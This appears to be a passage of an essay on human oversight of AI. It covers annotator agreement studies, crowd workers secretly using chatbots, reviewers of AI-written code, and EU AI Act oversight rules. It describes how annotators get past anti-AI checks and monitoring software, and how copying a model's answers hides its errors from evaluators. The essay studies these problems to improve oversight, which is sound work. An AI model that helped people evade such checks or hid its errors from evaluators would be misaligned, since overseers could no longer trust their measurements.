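In both groups of studies, crowd workers agreed with the students less than recent models did. All three kinds of annotator tended to disagree about the same texts, which suggests that some texts or instructions were ambiguous. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one study, agreement among the same three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. An employer who saw only the first figure might have replaced the annotators instead of rewriting the instructions.

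Labels that match those of three students can still be wrong. The students had training in political science but none in these tasks, and they did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed with one another more. A check of some of their labels against those of the original researchers and outside specialists found no sign that the students disagreed with these people more than with one another. A language model also helped write the instructions, which could have made them suit other models, but the main results held for three studies with their original, more detailed instructions.

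The comparison also doesn't show why the crowd workers agreed less. Nakamura and colleagues expected lower agreement because crowd workers have less incentive to pay attention, but the workers may also have lacked background knowledge. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy would have helped separate the effects of motivation and skill.

The result also depends on the task. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much agreement in a group of human annotators changed when a language model replaced one of them at a time. The change was small enough to treat the model as equivalent to a person for film ratings, but the test could not establish equivalence for judgements of political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

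### Two panels that rated different things

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives a strong reason not to blame such gaps on crowd workers' lack of skill. Narayanan used a public collection of 1,600 summaries, made up of 16 systems' summaries of the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. She had a language model rate them too.

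On average, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowd workers'. A developer could therefore report that the model was a fairly good judge or a useless one, depending on whether it compared the model with experts or crowd workers. Larger models agreed more with the experts, but a 64-fold increase in size did not improve agreement with the crowd workers.

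Each crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, whereas careless workers would have given scattered ratings. Both panels were consistent, but they were judging different things, and the experts predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the model did.

| | Experts | Crowd workers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in ratings explained by which system wrote the summary | 18–34% | 0.6–1.2% | 0.9% |
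| Variation explained by which article it summarised | 5–23% | 11–16% | 6% |

The crowd workers seem to have responded to something all 16 summaries of an article shared, perhaps how interesting or clear the story was. Their ratings contained almost no information about which system wrote better summaries. A developer who used only this panel would have rated a poor system about as highly as the best one, and the usual check of whether raters agree with one another would not have revealed the problem.

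Narayanan warns against concluding that the crowd workers were bad at the job. They had passed a screening, were native English speakers and earned an average of $12 an hour. Unlike the crowd workers, the experts rated everything twice and could see one another's first scores before the second round. She writes that the result "licenses no inference about annotator skill". The two panels' ratings may differ because of who the raters were, how they worked or both. To find out, someone would have to have each group use the other's procedure.

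Narayanan examined 13 datasets and found only one that allowed even this comparison between two groups of people rating the same items. Two of the others keep only the three annotators who agree most, out of as many as five. This overstates how much the original annotators agreed and leaves out the people who disagreed.

### Annotators who let AI do the rating

An annotator may also ask a chatbot to do the work. This is an extreme within-person change, because the same person holds the job but the chatbot makes the judgements.

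Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The true number affected is probably higher, since the most experienced researchers were more likely to have noticed such use. The most common signs were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast answers, each mentioned by 64% of the 44. Neither is proof, and style can't reveal AI use when workers only choose between answers. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

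The rate of language model use among participants seems to depend heavily on where researchers recruit them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and flagged 4 of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific for using a language model, compared with 41 of 49 (84%) on Amazon Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or may not have been separate people. The samples are small, and answering a survey is different from rating a model. But a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and both groups had met the same requirements for location and past approval.

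Researchers try to stop annotators from handing their work to AI. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), researchers told annotators not to use AI, blocked known AI agents that operate a web browser, and flagged anyone who selected and copied a post. Each batch of 30 posts also contained three items that told the annotator which label to choose, and the researchers discarded the batch if the annotator failed two of them. These items catch people who aren't reading, but they may miss someone who passes everything to a chatbot, because the chatbot can follow the instructions too.

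Hiring experts doesn't remove the temptation to use chatbots for the work. Dzieza describes a retail specialist whose job was to write requests that a model could not handle. Her target time fell from eight hours a task to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked chatbots how to make her request harder, and had another chatbot make the text sound more human. She evidently knew how to do the job, since she had been doing it before the target changed, but she no longer had enough time.

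Some employers show annotators a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective questions. Those who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but were no faster. When the researchers tested the model against these workers' annotations, its F1 score rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

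Annotators who copy a model's answers can hide its errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of items and annotators working alone are always right. If they copy the model on a random 40% of items, they hide 40% of its errors, and its measured error rate falls to 18% even though the model has not improved.

Developers pay crowd workers to label data because they want judgements that do not come from a model. This matters most when workers copy the model being tested. A developer who wants a model's labels can get them more cheaply without the crowd worker. One reason to allow copying is that a worker who secretly used a recent model might have supplied better labels, since such models agreed with attentive people better than crowd workers did in Nakamura and colleagues' tasks. Velutharambath and colleagues also accept that AI use may matter less for factual tasks than for studies of human opinion.

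### Engineers who review AI-written code

Software needs human judges less than most other work, because a computer can run a program and check the result. Dzieza says this is why models became competent at programming by trial and error while they were still unreliable elsewhere. According to the World Economic Forum piece on oversight, the best system in 2023 solved under 5% of one set of real problems from open-source software, and leading systems now solve well over 90% of a human-checked version of that set.

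Automated tests cover only what somebody thought to test. A program can pass them all and still expose customers' data or solve the wrong problem, so engineers also read the code. This review is close to what Bainbridge described, because finding a subtle flaw takes much the same knowledge as writing the program correctly.

The same engineers may also have less time for each line. If AI triples the amount of code a team produces and the engineers double their review time, they spend a third less time on each line than before. This may be reasonable if the AI makes fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are likely to be the ones that automatic tests missed.

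For now, reviewers may be quite experienced, because employers have cut back on hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI, such as programming. The next reviewers may have learned less. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who had worked with an AI assistant fell furthest behind those who had worked without one on questions about finding errors. Kwaku Ofori-Atta, an engineer with eight years' experience, told Gazetteer SF in September 2025 that he had seen less patience with new recruits and less training and mentoring for young developers. This is one person's impression, but it fits Ide's model, in which automation leaves experts with fewer novices to train.

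This evidence covers who is likely to review code and what they may know, but not how many flaws they miss. Companies could measure this more easily than most employers of checkers can, by planting known bugs in AI-written code and recording which engineers find them.

### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk AI systems between the companies that provide them and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that people can oversee it, and to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both articles start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

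The duty in Article 26 concerns people who oversee a system in use, such as a recruiter who checks its ranking of candidates. An annotator who rated a model's answers during training is not normally an overseer in this sense, however much her ratings influenced the model. The article therefore does little about the pay, targets and secrecy that affect her judgement.

European data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect a person. The World Economic Forum piece explains that regulators do not accept a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data. The piece also criticises Articles 4 (AI literacy) and 14 (oversight) of the AI Act for largely assuming a stable relationship between what people can do and what machines can do. An organisation can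 give someone the power to stop a system without knowing whether she can tell when to use it.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a standard test of how well overseers catch errors. An organisation could show that its overseers had attended a course and had permission to override the system, and still not know what share of errors they catch. Existing tests in AI work mostly measure other things. xAI tested subject knowledge, and attention checks show whether a crowd worker is reading.

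Aviation and breast screening have stricter rules. Airline pilots must demonstrate their flying at regular checks, and radiologists must read a minimum number of mammograms to keep in practice. The World Economic Forum piece proposes both kinds of rule for AI overseers, who would have to show that they can override a system and would regularly do the work without it. Under these rules, a recruiter would have to find errors planted in an AI system's rankings and assess some candidates before seeing how the system ranked them.
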